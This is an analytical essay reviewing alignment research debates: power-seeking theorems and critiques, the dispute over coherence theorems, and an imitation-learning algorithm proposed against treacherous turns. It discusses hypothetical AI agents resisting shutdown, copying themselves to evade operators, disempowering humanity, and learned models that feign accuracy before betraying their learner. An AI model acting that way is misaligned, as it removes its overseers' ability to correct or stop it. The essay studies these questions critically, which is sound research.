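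Forum commenters discussed this using a version of Pac-Man with five googolplex different "game over" screens. Turner agreed that if the agent's reward function could tell all those screens apart, optimal policies would tend to die at once, because dying would offer so many choices. But he denied that people can imagine whatever states they like. He argued that the agent's design determines what it can observe and do, the world determines what follows, and together these determine the MDP. Another commenter replied that people are still free to choose the design, and that a coarse enough description of Pac-Man, with only three states, would make the tendency disappear. After a private conversation, the two agreed that once the design is fixed, the rest is a fact about the world. That answer is sensible for an existing system, but nobody can start counting the states of a future system whose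 design is unknown.

A harder case added a log of everything the agent has done to the description of the world. The log changes nothing else, but two different sequences of actions can no longer lead to the same state. If the agent always has the same number of actions, every state branches in the same way, and with independent random rewards every state has the same POWER. Turner accepted this, and also that most goals over the enlarged world would favour no particular action, because a reward function can now pick out any sequence of actions. He expected the goals that people actually give machines to be simpler, so that power-seeking would still occur in practice. This is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about which goals people choose, and the theorem was attractive largely because it seemed not to need such an assumption.

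The commenter who had spent 40 hours on the paper found two smaller problems. Turner and colleagues had suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase in a room. The commenter pointed out that every reward function favouring an intact vase has a mirror image favouring a broken one, and that many more are indifferent. Turner replied that he had underspecified the claim, which should have been that most agents will not break the vase immediately.

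The other problem was with random environments. If Pac-Man's ghosts move at random and their positions are part of the state, no policy leads with certainty to one particular final state, except when Pac-Man dies immediately. Relabelling can't turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so the outcomes available if Pac-Man survives include no relabelled copy of the outcome where he dies, and the result about shutdown does not apply. The theorems formally cover random environments, but their conditions may seldom hold there. A volunteer pointed out this problem, which is the kind of detail one expects a good referee to catch.

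### A broader theorem and a disavowal

At NeurIPS the following year, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) addressed the gap that Ngo had pointed to. They state in the abstract that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal". Their new condition is retargetability, which roughly means that changing a setting of the decision-maker, such as its reward function, can redirect its choices towards other outcomes. It covers decision-makers ranging from optimal ones to those that learn by interacting with an environment.

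As a rough illustration from the candy game, suppose an agent picks the best treat 60% of the time, the second-best 30% and the worst 10%. It waits with probability 40% when candy is the best treat, 70% when candy is second-best and 90% when candy is the worst. Waiting is therefore more likely than taking candy in four of the six reward arrangements, although the agent is far from optimal. An agent that always takes candy, whatever the rewards, can't be redirected and has no tendency to wait.

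This removes the assumption of optimality. The result still relies on counting, because it concerns most settings of the decision-maker rather than the settings its designers are likely to end up with.

In May 2023 Turner put a note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do, and he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had first absorbed his later essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner's later view is that training uses reward as a signal to adjust a network, and the resulting system need not want reward or anything the reward function describes. He planned to add the warning to related posts, and recommended the 2022 paper for its more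 realistic treatment of reward.

The note appeared nearly three and a half years after the original post, and it is unusually blunt for an author writing about his own best-known work. Anyone who opens the post now sees the note before the argument. The conference abstract by Turner and colleagues has no such warning, so a reader who finds the work through the academic literature is unlikely to learn that the lead author changed his mind.

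### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic who came to the theorem through that literature, cites the conference papers but not the note in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026). That paper appears to be a retitled revision of a November 2024 working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, whose opening it repeats almost word for word.

Thorstad separates claims that writers about instrumental convergence often conflate. One is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare matters too. The argument that AI threatens humanity's survival needs a still stronger claim, that many agents are likely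 to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

By that standard, the theorem covers very little. Thorstad quotes Turner and colleagues' claim that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", and their conjecture that very patient ones would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad objects that resistance to shutdown matters mainly once an agent is already pursuing something disastrous, since it explains why people couldn't simply switch the agent off. Preserving one's options also falls far short of world domination, and disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer other agents to interact with.

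A fair reply to part of this is that the theorem counts goals of every kind, so if it carried over to real systems, even a machine with a harmless goal would have a reason to resist its operators. That conflict would not require any wish to disempower people. But the theorem does not establish how far the conflict would go. A machine could avoid shutdown by copying itself to a spare server, and the theorem does not imply that it would be more likely to seize power instead.

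One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. The agent can move freely among these states and, as the theorem requires, can also stay where it is. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that most agents would enter it. Each state could stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep, so if Turner and colleagues accept this implication, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. They could instead answer that a sophisticated agent would see the states as much the same and value them alike, but then counting states is not a good guide to whether agents avoid shutdown.

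This repeats the problem of the "game over" screens, five years later in the case of the revised paper, and Turner had already accepted the first answer for optimal policies. A defender could add that Dreamland would be useless in practice because people build machines to do work. They would put the rewards outside Dreamland, and an agent rewarded for designing bridges would have no reason to go in. That seems right, and Dreamland would therefore fail as a safety measure. But the defender has predicted the agent's behaviour from what its designers would reward, without counting arrangements, and so has conceded Thorstad's main point about the theorem.

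The remaining objection is to shuffling an agent's values and counting the results. Thorstad imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, so it will shut itself down. If two of its values were swapped, it may prefer one of the rooms, but an agent acts on the values it has. The count would be informative if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values, which Thorstad doubts. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things one could do to her increases the number of bad arrangements without making any of them more likely.

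The best answer is that the comparison assumes training is about as reliable as a decent upbringing, which many alignment researchers doubt. Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do if it had the means to act. Still, doubts about training must rest on evidence about training, which the theorem does not provide.

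Thorstad's paper also contains errors. It states that, at any discount rate, entering the left-hand room beats shutdown in at least as many arrangements as shutdown beats it. As Thorstad describes the rooms, the agent first passes through an entrance where it cannot stay, so the claim fails for very impatient agents in the same way as in the candy game. The claim holds for patient agents, and the mistake only makes the theorem look stronger than it is. Thorstad also lists a 2020 handbook chapter on merging with AI, by Cody Turner and Susan Schneider, among the theorems built on the 2021 model. Cody Turner is not the Turner who co-wrote the 2021 paper.

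## The dispute over whether coherence theorems exist

The power-seeking theorems describe agents that maximise expected reward, but do not explain why an advanced AI would be that kind of agent. For about fifteen years, writers on the forums had a standard answer. They claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy unless it maximises expected utility. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. A very capable machine would presumably stop making such mistakes, so it would end up maximising expected utility. (An agent maximises expected utility if we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.)

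In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody had proved a coherence theorem. Thornley argued that the theorems people cited were all correct but that people had described them incorrectly. The post's appendix lists fourteen papers, posts, talks and web pages that contain some version of the incorrect description.

### What the cited theorems assume

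The best-known theorem in this dispute is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It has four axioms and concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with known probabilities.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
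- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The theorem includes nothing about strategies or losses, so it can't imply that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose anything. The other results people cited differ in their assumptions and conclusions.

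| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem | axioms like the four above, but no given probabilities | the agent maximises expected utility, with probabilities inferred from its preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | the agent bets according to its degrees of belief | it avoids a guaranteed loss only if those beliefs obey the laws of probability |
| Complete class theorem | complete and transitive preferences | undominated strategies are those that maximise expected utility for some probabilities |
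| Money-pump arguments | the agent accepts certain trades | an agent that breaks a given axiom ends up worse off |

Of the theorems on Thornley's list, only the complete class theorem connects domination with expected utility. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 8 in rain and 5 in dry weather, and leaving it at home is worth 1 and 10. Carrying it maximises expected utility if the chance of rain is 50%, and leaving it does so if the chance is 20%. Carrying a broken umbrella, worth 1 and 5, is never best, because leaving it at home is better if there is any chance of dry weather, and carrying a working one is better if rain is certain. According to the theorem, a strategy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a nonzero probability.

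But the 8, 5, 1 and 10 are already utilities. An agent that could not rank getting wet against having its hands free would have no such numbers. As Thornley explained in a comment, the proof first turns each strategy into a list of numbers, which requires completeness. It then draws a boundary between the available lists and the better ones, and reads the probabilities off that boundary.

### Thornley's argument

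Thornley set out the standard argument in two premises. The first is that there are theorems showing that agents are liable to follow dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that such agents can be represented as expected utility maximisers, and writers usually add that they will therefore gather resources and resist shutdown. Critics had already attacked other parts of this argument, but Thornley attacked the first premise, which anyone could have checked by looking up the theorems.

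Thornley traced the premise to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who proposed to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Omohundro left out the completeness and continuity axioms. For choices under uncertainty, he relied on a 1987 paper in which Green assumes every axiom except independence and claims only to give independence qualified support.

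The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in a 2022 book. The book came too late to support what people had been writing since 2007. A money pump also works only on agents that accept the trades, so it is not a theorem about every agent. Gustafsson acknowledges in a footnote that he assumes completeness in arguing for the other three axioms, so those arguments fail if his argument for completeness does.

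### From A to B to A-minus

Completeness rules out *preferential gaps*, where an agent has no preference between two options but isn't indifferent between them either. This condition can look trivial, because an agent has to choose something and a lack of preference is easily mistaken for indifference. Thornley tells the two apart by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an eleventh. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar, in which case they have a preferential gap.

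Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg less a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but ranks neither against B. It starts with A and accepts a trader's offer to swap it for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B. It then accepts the trader's offer to swap B for A-minus. The agent has its egg back and is a dollar poorer, although it knew about both offers in advance. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, suggested this money pump in 1997.

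The agent's preferences permitted both trades but required neither. Thornley proposed that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once it has given up A (the egg), it may keep B (the album) but may not take A-minus. It ends up with the album, which it doesn't rank below the egg.

Thornley also proved that the rule never makes the agent act against a preference, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the coming offers and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up A for a choice between B and C, and B is worse than A. The rule then requires C, which is a problem only if the agent prefers B to C. In that case, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have given up A for two worse options.

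However, an agent can follow this rule and still end up with a worse option than it could have had. Suppose the trader will swap A for B and then B for A-plus, the egg with an extra dollar. An agent that expects to stop at B has no reason to start trading, so it may keep A. It obeys the rule because it has not turned anything down before, but it could have had A-plus. Thornley describes this case in a footnote, as an objection to John Wentworth's rule of trading only for something you strictly prefer, and counts the result as a dominated strategy. The claim that Thornley's own rule gives immunity to "all possible money-pumps for Completeness" is therefore too strong.

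To fix this, the agent can list every possible plan at the start, discard any whose outcome is worse than another's, and stick to one of the rest. No later step will go against its preferences, because any better outcome it could reach later would already have been on the list. So an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid these losses, as Thornley claimed, but it has to look ahead as well as back.

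In the comments, a reader pointed out a different flaw in the rule. Suppose the agent turns down a sure thing, X, for a gamble that it prefers, and the gamble goes badly. Someone then offers X-minus, which is worse than X but better than what the agent now has. The rule requires the agent to refuse, which is silly. Thornley agreed and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has resolved no uncertainty in the meantime.

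Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind, arguing that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. An agent holding B should therefore ignore the A it gave up. Taking A-minus is then blameless, and the mistake must have been giving up A. He uses this principle to build a second money pump, in which the agent's preferences force it into the loss. This may be a good principle of rationality, but the forum argument was a prediction about machines, and a machine that remembers giving up A can still refuse A-minus.

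### Earlier warnings

Rohin Shah criticised coherence arguments in 2018 using the example of a robot that only twitches at random. If we assign utility 1 to whatever the robot does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the robot maximises expected utility perfectly. We can do the same for any behaviour, so maximising expected utility doesn't show that an agent pursues goals, let alone dangerous ones. Shah also pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes preferences for granted, which is close to Thornley's objection. Yet Shah opened the same post by repeating the argument's first premise, that anyone who departs from expected utility theory "must be executing a dominated strategy", and Thornley lists the post among the mistaken sources.

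Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. About two years before Thornley's post, Wentworth supplied one possible connection in an annual-review assessment of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, probably the best-known statement of the standard argument. Wentworth complained that critics kept attacking the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which the essay never mentions. In Wentworth's account, the main coherence theorems derive an agent's probabilities instead of assuming them. Roughly, they show that a system either acts like an expected utility maximiser or throws away resources it could have kept without giving up anything else.

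The mention of resources matters because we can't tell a loss from a purchase without specifying a resource. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back may have wasted the money or spent it on a holiday. Once we specify a resource, such as money or energy, we can infer preferences from how a system uses it. A system that uses energy to get from Y to X prefers X. (Wentworth's review has X and Y the wrong way round.) A bacterium swimming towards food has to use limited energy efficiently, and Wentworth expected the theorems to yield real predictions about it. The twitching robot uses energy that it could have saved, so it no longer automatically counts as coherent.

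Wentworth admitted that the theorems assume that resources exist, and listed other weaknesses. One is a counterexample to the general claim Wentworth had just made. An idealised financial market wastes no resources, but economists have shown that it does not, in general, behave like a single expected utility maximiser. Wentworth thought the theorems do not account for this because they assume a system without internal state, and concluded that the "real" coherence theorem was still undiscovered. Thornley's appendix quotes Wentworth's general claim but not the counterexample that follows it.

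Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts answered Shah in March 2021 with *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Grace (2021) argued that coherence can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. One of Grace's examples is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could suppose that the program enjoys this sequence for its own sake, but if it wants the membership and the money, both it and its makers have a reason to change its behaviour. Grace expected such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, though perhaps not quickly, since hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent.

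Another of the examples tacitly assumes completeness. A creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, and Grace expected it to settle on a single price, such as twelve. With this preferential gap, the creature could lose five blue balls by buying a red one for fifteen and selling it for ten. But it could also avoid that loss without settling on a single price, by remembering that it gave fifteen and refusing to sell for less.

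Grace offered the standard argument as a reconstruction, "making no claim about my own beliefs here". In a footnote, Grace doubted that an incoherent creature would want to reform by its own lights, but said the post would assume the arguments had "this implication that seems commonly attributed to them". This implication was the argument's weak point, and Grace questioned it two years before Thornley's post. LessWrong's moderators curated the copy that KatjaGrace (2021) posted there, and both Shah and Richard Ngo commented on it, but the claim stayed in circulation.

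### Was the title an overstatement too?

Many readers of Thornley's post objected to its title. One thought, on seeing the title, that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would surely count as a coherence theorem. Another argued that the same method would produce a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems". Its author would define a voting impossibility theorem as one that covers every possible voting system, note that Kenneth Arrow's theorem has assumptions, and accuse everyone who had ever used the phrase of error.

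Thornley answered that the post defined the term in its second sentence, that the definition followed earlier writers, and that the full claim was too long for a title. One could defend the title of the toy theorem about honest forecasts in much the same way, but this defence doesn't help people who see only the title. Thornley's title is an overstatement, even though the post was written to correct another overstatement. Thornley did not mind how others used "coherence theorem", as long as they stopped claiming that a theorem shows that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.

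Yudkowsky's essay defines coherence theorems more loosely, as theorems showing that an agent that avoids hurting itself in some particular way must be coherent in some corresponding way. Thornley replied that, however one fills in the details, either no such theorem exists or the theorem does not support the conclusion about advanced AI.

Shah defended the earlier writers on more general grounds: "Converting math into English is a tricky business." Shah argued that an English sentence can't list every assumption of a theorem, so authors should mention the ones their readers might reject. To show that theorems about avoiding losses exist, Shah proved a small one. If an agent puts a price on every switch between worlds, and no series of trades can drain its money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that its conclusion is much weaker than expected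 utility maximization. Shah agreed that there were no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense and that the small theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch.

Shah's standard is reasonable, but the earlier writers don't meet it. The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, so the earlier writers could have expected some readers to reject it. They could have mentioned it in only a few words, such as "an agent with complete preferences".

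Yudkowsky tried to prove a coherence theorem in the comments. If an agent's preferences ran in a circle, he would charge it a penny for each trade around the circle. If it couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completed a cycle, and he claimed it would have no reason to object. He argued that this, together with the complete class theorem, refuted the title's claim that no coherence theorems exist. But the agent does have a reason to object, because it can see that the swap leads to something worse than what it gave up.

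Thornley also pointed out that the first step rules out circular preferences but does not establish transitivity. An agent can prefer A to B and B to C while having a gap between A and C. Another reader proposed a money pump for that case. The agent picks C over A, then pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, and ends up with A and two pennies fewer. Thornley replied that an agent that could foresee this would pick A at the start. The reader answered that the agent would then pay a penny for A just to keep the later offers away. Thornley was inclined to call that irrational, but it isn't a dominated strategy, because the agent never settles for something worse than another outcome it could have had. Thornley had begun to doubt that real machines would know all their trades in advance, and conceded that not knowing them might give machines a reason to have transitive preferences.

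Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock can count as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete, while the agent in the example definitely prefers A to A-minus. Yudkowsky wanted an example of actual choices, and the discussion turned to whether an agent can be dominated by passing up free money. Several readers asked how the agent in the post would do that, but got no answer. A good answer, given how Thornley had worded the rule, would have been that the agent could keep the egg when the egg and a dollar were available.

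### Can completeness be defended?

Some readers defended completeness by looking only at behaviour. Charlie Steiner argued that an agent following Thornley's rule will gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, because each choice constrains later ones. For example, once it has chosen A over B, it has to treat A as better than B-minus. Thornley accepted this, but noted that many gaps in the agent's preferences remain after such a choice. The agent may still be unable to rank A against B-plus, and filling every gap could take a very long time or never happen.

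Other readers expected an intelligent machine to work out whether the egg or the album was more valuable, since computing power is plentiful and the choices that worry safety researchers have high stakes. This is plausible for any one choice, but ranking every possible pair of outcomes could still take more computation than it is worth. People are also intelligent and have gaps in their preferences, and a machine that learned its values from people might learn those gaps too.

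One commenter suggested that expected utility maximisers may be a simple and natural kind of agent, so anyone who builds a very powerful system will probably get something close to one. Thornley thought this might well be right. It would be a reason to expect complete preferences from the start, whereas the forum argument was that an agent without complete preferences would move towards them to avoid losses.

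A weaker coherence theorem may still hold. A commenter conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it rolled a die to choose a utility function before each game and then maximised that function. The agent prefers A to B if A scores higher under every function on the die, and it has a gap in its preferences if the functions rank A and B differently. Such an agent has some structure to its preferences but no single goal. Thornley replied that the conjecture roughly matched a theorem already in the academic literature.

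The dispute matters for AI design. In 2024 Thornley proposed designing AI systems with incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being shut down. Researchers at MIRI, an alignment research institute, had earlier failed to design a machine that accepts shutdown, and Thornley said this was because they considered only agents with complete preferences.

### Corrections and refereed work

Shah corrected the title of the post "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior" by replacing "imply" with "entail". Fernandez's reply uses the old title, and Thornley was citing the new one by 2023. "Entail" limits the claim to logical necessity, which makes it compatible with Grace's argument about probability. At least one later commenter still called the title false and thought it had misled many people.

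Yudkowsky's essay changed less, if at all. In March 2025, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* still described coherence theorems as "a very large family", of which Yudkowsky claimed to know less than 5%. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, another page on Thornley's list, credits Shah with the point that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. That point is a useful warning about what follows from maximising expected utility, but it does not address whether an agent must do so to avoid losses. Thornley corrected the trading rule only in the comments, and the body of the post still has the original version.

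Participants in the annual review revisited these disagreements without settling them. One reviewer praised Shah's post for limiting the valid arguments people could give for worrying about goal-directed AI. Vanessa Kosoy agreed with its central argument but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever made the claim it attacked. Shah replied that this didn't really matter, because "readers come away with that impression". When Yudkowsky's essay came up for review, Shah opposed including it in the alignment section of the resulting book unless someone added an explanation of why coherence arguments matter for alignment. Shah also reported that forum users misused the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem less often than before 2018, though some still did. Thornley's post became eligible for review at the end of 2024. In a late comment, a user dismissed it as an attack on a "weak man", and Thornley replied that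 the argument had been prominent on LessWrong for a long time.

Scholars outside the forums had published the ideas needed for the correction long before. Aumann had questioned completeness in 1962, and Chang had described the trap with A, B and A-minus in 1997. Neither was writing about AI, and the forum writers who cited the theorems apparently either didn't consult this work or didn't see that it applied.

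When Thornley emailed the philosopher Adam Bales for comments on a draft, Bales replied with his own draft on the same subject. Bales's paper, *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, appeared in the refereed journal *Philosophical Studies* later in 2023. It also concludes that the argument from exploitation to expected utility fails, although Bales takes a somewhat different view of money pumps. Thornley's correction appeared on the forum a few months before Bales's appeared in the journal, and about fifteen years after Omohundro's paper.

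## A paper posted as a formal solution to inner alignment

In February 2021, two years before Thornley's post, Michael Cohen of the University of Oxford announced a theorem on the Alignment Forum under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The paper behind the post, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), describes a machine that learns to copy a person's choices. Its title and abstract don't mention inner alignment. As with the power-seeking theorem of 2019, the proofs were not in dispute.

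Training a system means searching for one that does well on some objective, but the search may find a system that pursues a goal of its own. The Alignment Forum's *Inner Alignment* page defines inner alignment as the problem of making sure that such a system, called a mesa-optimizer, has the same objective as the training process. For example, evolution selected humans for reproducing, but humans use birth control.

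Cohen's learner tries to act as a human demonstrator would. It has a long list of candidate models, each of which predicts what the demonstrator will do next. One of these models might itself be an agent. It could predict the demonstrator perfectly for years, so that the learner comes to rely on it, and then predict something disastrous to get the learner to do it. Forum writers call this a treacherous turn.

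### Asking when the models disagree

The learner gives every model a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Each time the demonstrator chooses an action, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. The learner's own choices don't change the weights.

The learner then ranks the models by weight and keeps the top few. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designer sets. Suppose α is 0.1 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04. The third model stays because its weight, 0.1, is more than a tenth of 0.9, or 0.09. The fourth drops out because its weight, 0.06, is less than the 0.096 it would need.

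Suppose two models remain and there are two possible actions. One model gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The learner takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which is 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks the demonstrator to choose.

If the first model is correct, the demonstrator chooses the second action 30% of the times the learner asks. The second action therefore has a total probability of 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is 1.2 times what it would be if the demonstrator made every choice. In general, if θ is the probability of asking and the correct model is among those kept, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator.

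The algorithm handles a treacherous turn the same way. Suppose the treacherous model gives a catastrophic action probability 1, while the correct model gives a safe action probability 1. The lowest probability that either model gives each action is 0, so the learner is certain to ask the demonstrator. The demonstrator picks the safe action, and the treacherous model's weight falls to zero because it gave that action probability 0.

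### What the theorems guarantee

All the results require the true demonstrator to be one of the models on the list, with a prior weight w greater than zero. The learner must also be able to do exact calculations with the whole list, which may be infinite, and the demonstrator must always be available to answer. The results about bad events also require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, meaning that neither the world nor the demonstrator may react to whether a given action came from the learner or the demonstrator. In the introduction to the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues nevertheless call the demonstrator's place on the list "the only assumption".

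The first guarantee is that the true model probably stays among those kept. The chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w, because the inverse of its weight does not rise on average and so is unlikely ever to climb from 1/w to 1/α.

The second guarantee limits the asking. If we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the average total is at most

s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³,

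where |A| is the number of possible actions. This can be enormous. With two actions, a prior weight of 1% on the true model and a 10% risk of losing it, α is 0.001 and s is about 4.8 trillion. A learner that asked at every step for 150,000 years, at one step a second, would still be within the limit. The true number of questions may be far smaller, and Cohen wrote in the post that the authors felt the bounds could be much tighter.

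According to the abstract, queries to the demonstrator "rapidly diminish in frequency". They do diminish, but a limit on the cubes allows a slow decline. The share of steps on which the learner asks might fall only as fast as one over the cube root of the number of steps, so reducing it to a tenth could take a thousand times as many steps. "Rapidly" is therefore a small overstatement, and it remains in the journal version's abstract. That version's sketch of one proof also says the expected number of queries over t steps grows as t², which can't be right because the learner asks at most once per step. The proof itself uses the correct power, t^(2/3).

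The main theorem, "Preserving Unlikeliness", concerns a bad event that the demonstrator would cause within t steps with probability p. It gives an upper limit on the probability that the learner causes the same event while the true model stays among those kept. This limit shrinks to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. A limit of 1 or more rules nothing out, and the inequality in the proof gives a limit below 1 only when p is less than e to the power −(t²s)^(1/3). With the numbers above and a thousand steps, p would have to be below about 1 in 10^734,000.

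A cruder argument gives a tighter bound here. Since θ is never more than 1, each step can at most double the event's probability, so a thousand steps can multiply it by at most about 10^301. With these numbers, the theorem's bound becomes tighter than the cruder one only after about 14 trillion steps.

The guarantee is much stronger for events the demonstrator would never cause. If p is zero, the learner cannot cause the event either, as long as the true model stays among those kept. Cohen and colleagues argue that such events deserve special attention because people may have very good reasons never to let them happen.

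The condition about the true model matters more than the 2021 version suggests. In an informal note there, the authors remark that it would be strange for most bad events to be correlated with whether the true model stays. That is reasonable for ordinary accidents, but a treacherous agent has good reason to wait until the true model has dropped out, so one should expect the correlation in the case that inner alignment is about. In the example, the theorem leaves up to a 10% chance of disaster uncovered. The designer can reduce this chance by lowering α, but halving α multiplies the limit on asking by eight.

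### How many questions would it take?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, opened the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* before reading the paper. He asked how the number of questions depended on the prior weight of the true model, and gave an example in which that dependence had to be bad.

There are N equally likely models, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, all the bad models output the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad model outputs a wrong action and all the rest output the right one. When one model differs from the rest, the learner can't tell whether it is the correct one, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano guessed that w for a human demonstrator was probably less than 2^(−10^14), which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

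Cohen noted that the learner would rule out some of the bad models along the way but accepted the conclusion, adding that "the bound I prove is worse". It is much worse, because α has to shrink along with w to keep the risk of losing the true model fixed, and the limit on how much the learner asks then grows as 1/w⁴.

But Cohen thought the example was unrealistic. He argued that most wrong models would make mistakes almost immediately, and each question would eliminate a large share of them. Only the treacherous models would remain, and the number of questions would then depend on their prior weight relative to the true model's. Christiano replied that the theorem did not help much if safety rested on this extra argument, which Cohen had not proved. Cohen agreed, and suspected that any formal version might just state the argument in mathematics and call it "Assumption 2".

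The two also disagreed about how large the ratio would be. Christiano argued that if a treacherous model takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the true one, there are about 2^100 treacherous models at least as simple as the truth. Cohen expected the true model to be simpler, because a treacherous model has to compute both the right prediction and when to betray. Christiano objected that a short program can generate a longer one and then run it, so the part that computes the truth need not be shorter than the whole. He also pointed out that if Cohen was right, nobody would need a special algorithm, since the learner could use the simplest model. Cohen said that this was his main view, and that he worked on inner alignment in case it was wrong.

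I think this exchange does the most to weaken the claim in the title. If treacherous models are simpler than the truth, the number of questions may be unmanageable, and if they are not, the problem may not need this solution. The algorithm could be valuable if treacherous models are only slightly simpler, but neither person in the exchange could say how likely that was.

Vanessa Kosoy then sketched a different algorithm in a comment. It assumes two possible actions, a predictable demonstrator, a true model with a prior weight of at least δ, and malign models whose prior weights add up to no more than ε. The learner adds up the weight of the surviving models that predict each action. It acts if one action leads by more than ε, since the malign models can't account for such a lead, or if all the surviving models predict the same action. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator. While the surviving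 weight is well above ε, each question roughly halves it, and after that each question removes at least one model of weight δ or more. The total number of questions is therefore on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives about 17 questions, ignoring constant factors.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for a predictable human and a learner that tracks every model. He still thought ε/δ might be 2^100 or more, and that efficient learning algorithms would probably run one model most of the time instead of the whole list. He also questioned whether it was always safe to stop and ask, since many well-behaved systems might stop at once. Kosoy had listed the safety of asking as an assumption and said it should be questioned.

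### A solution for which kind of learner?

Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the paper that first defined inner alignment, wrote that Cohen had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away". He read Cohen's paper as assuming that the trained system was a perfect Bayesian, one that updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In practice, researchers train a neural network and hope it does the right thing, and Hubinger considered this lack of control the whole problem.

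Kosoy called the comment "completely unfair", because even a perfect Bayesian can end up relying on a treacherous model. Rohin Shah addressed the misunderstanding by explaining that in Cohen's paper, Bayesian updating plays the part of the training process, and the models it selects are the ones that might be treacherous. One of them might simulate an alien civilisation that works out where it is, predicts accurately to get selected, and eventually betrays the learner. The algorithm does something to address this, so Shah thought it was at least "solution-like". But he shared Hubinger's view that the paper mostly left out what makes inner alignment hard in practice.

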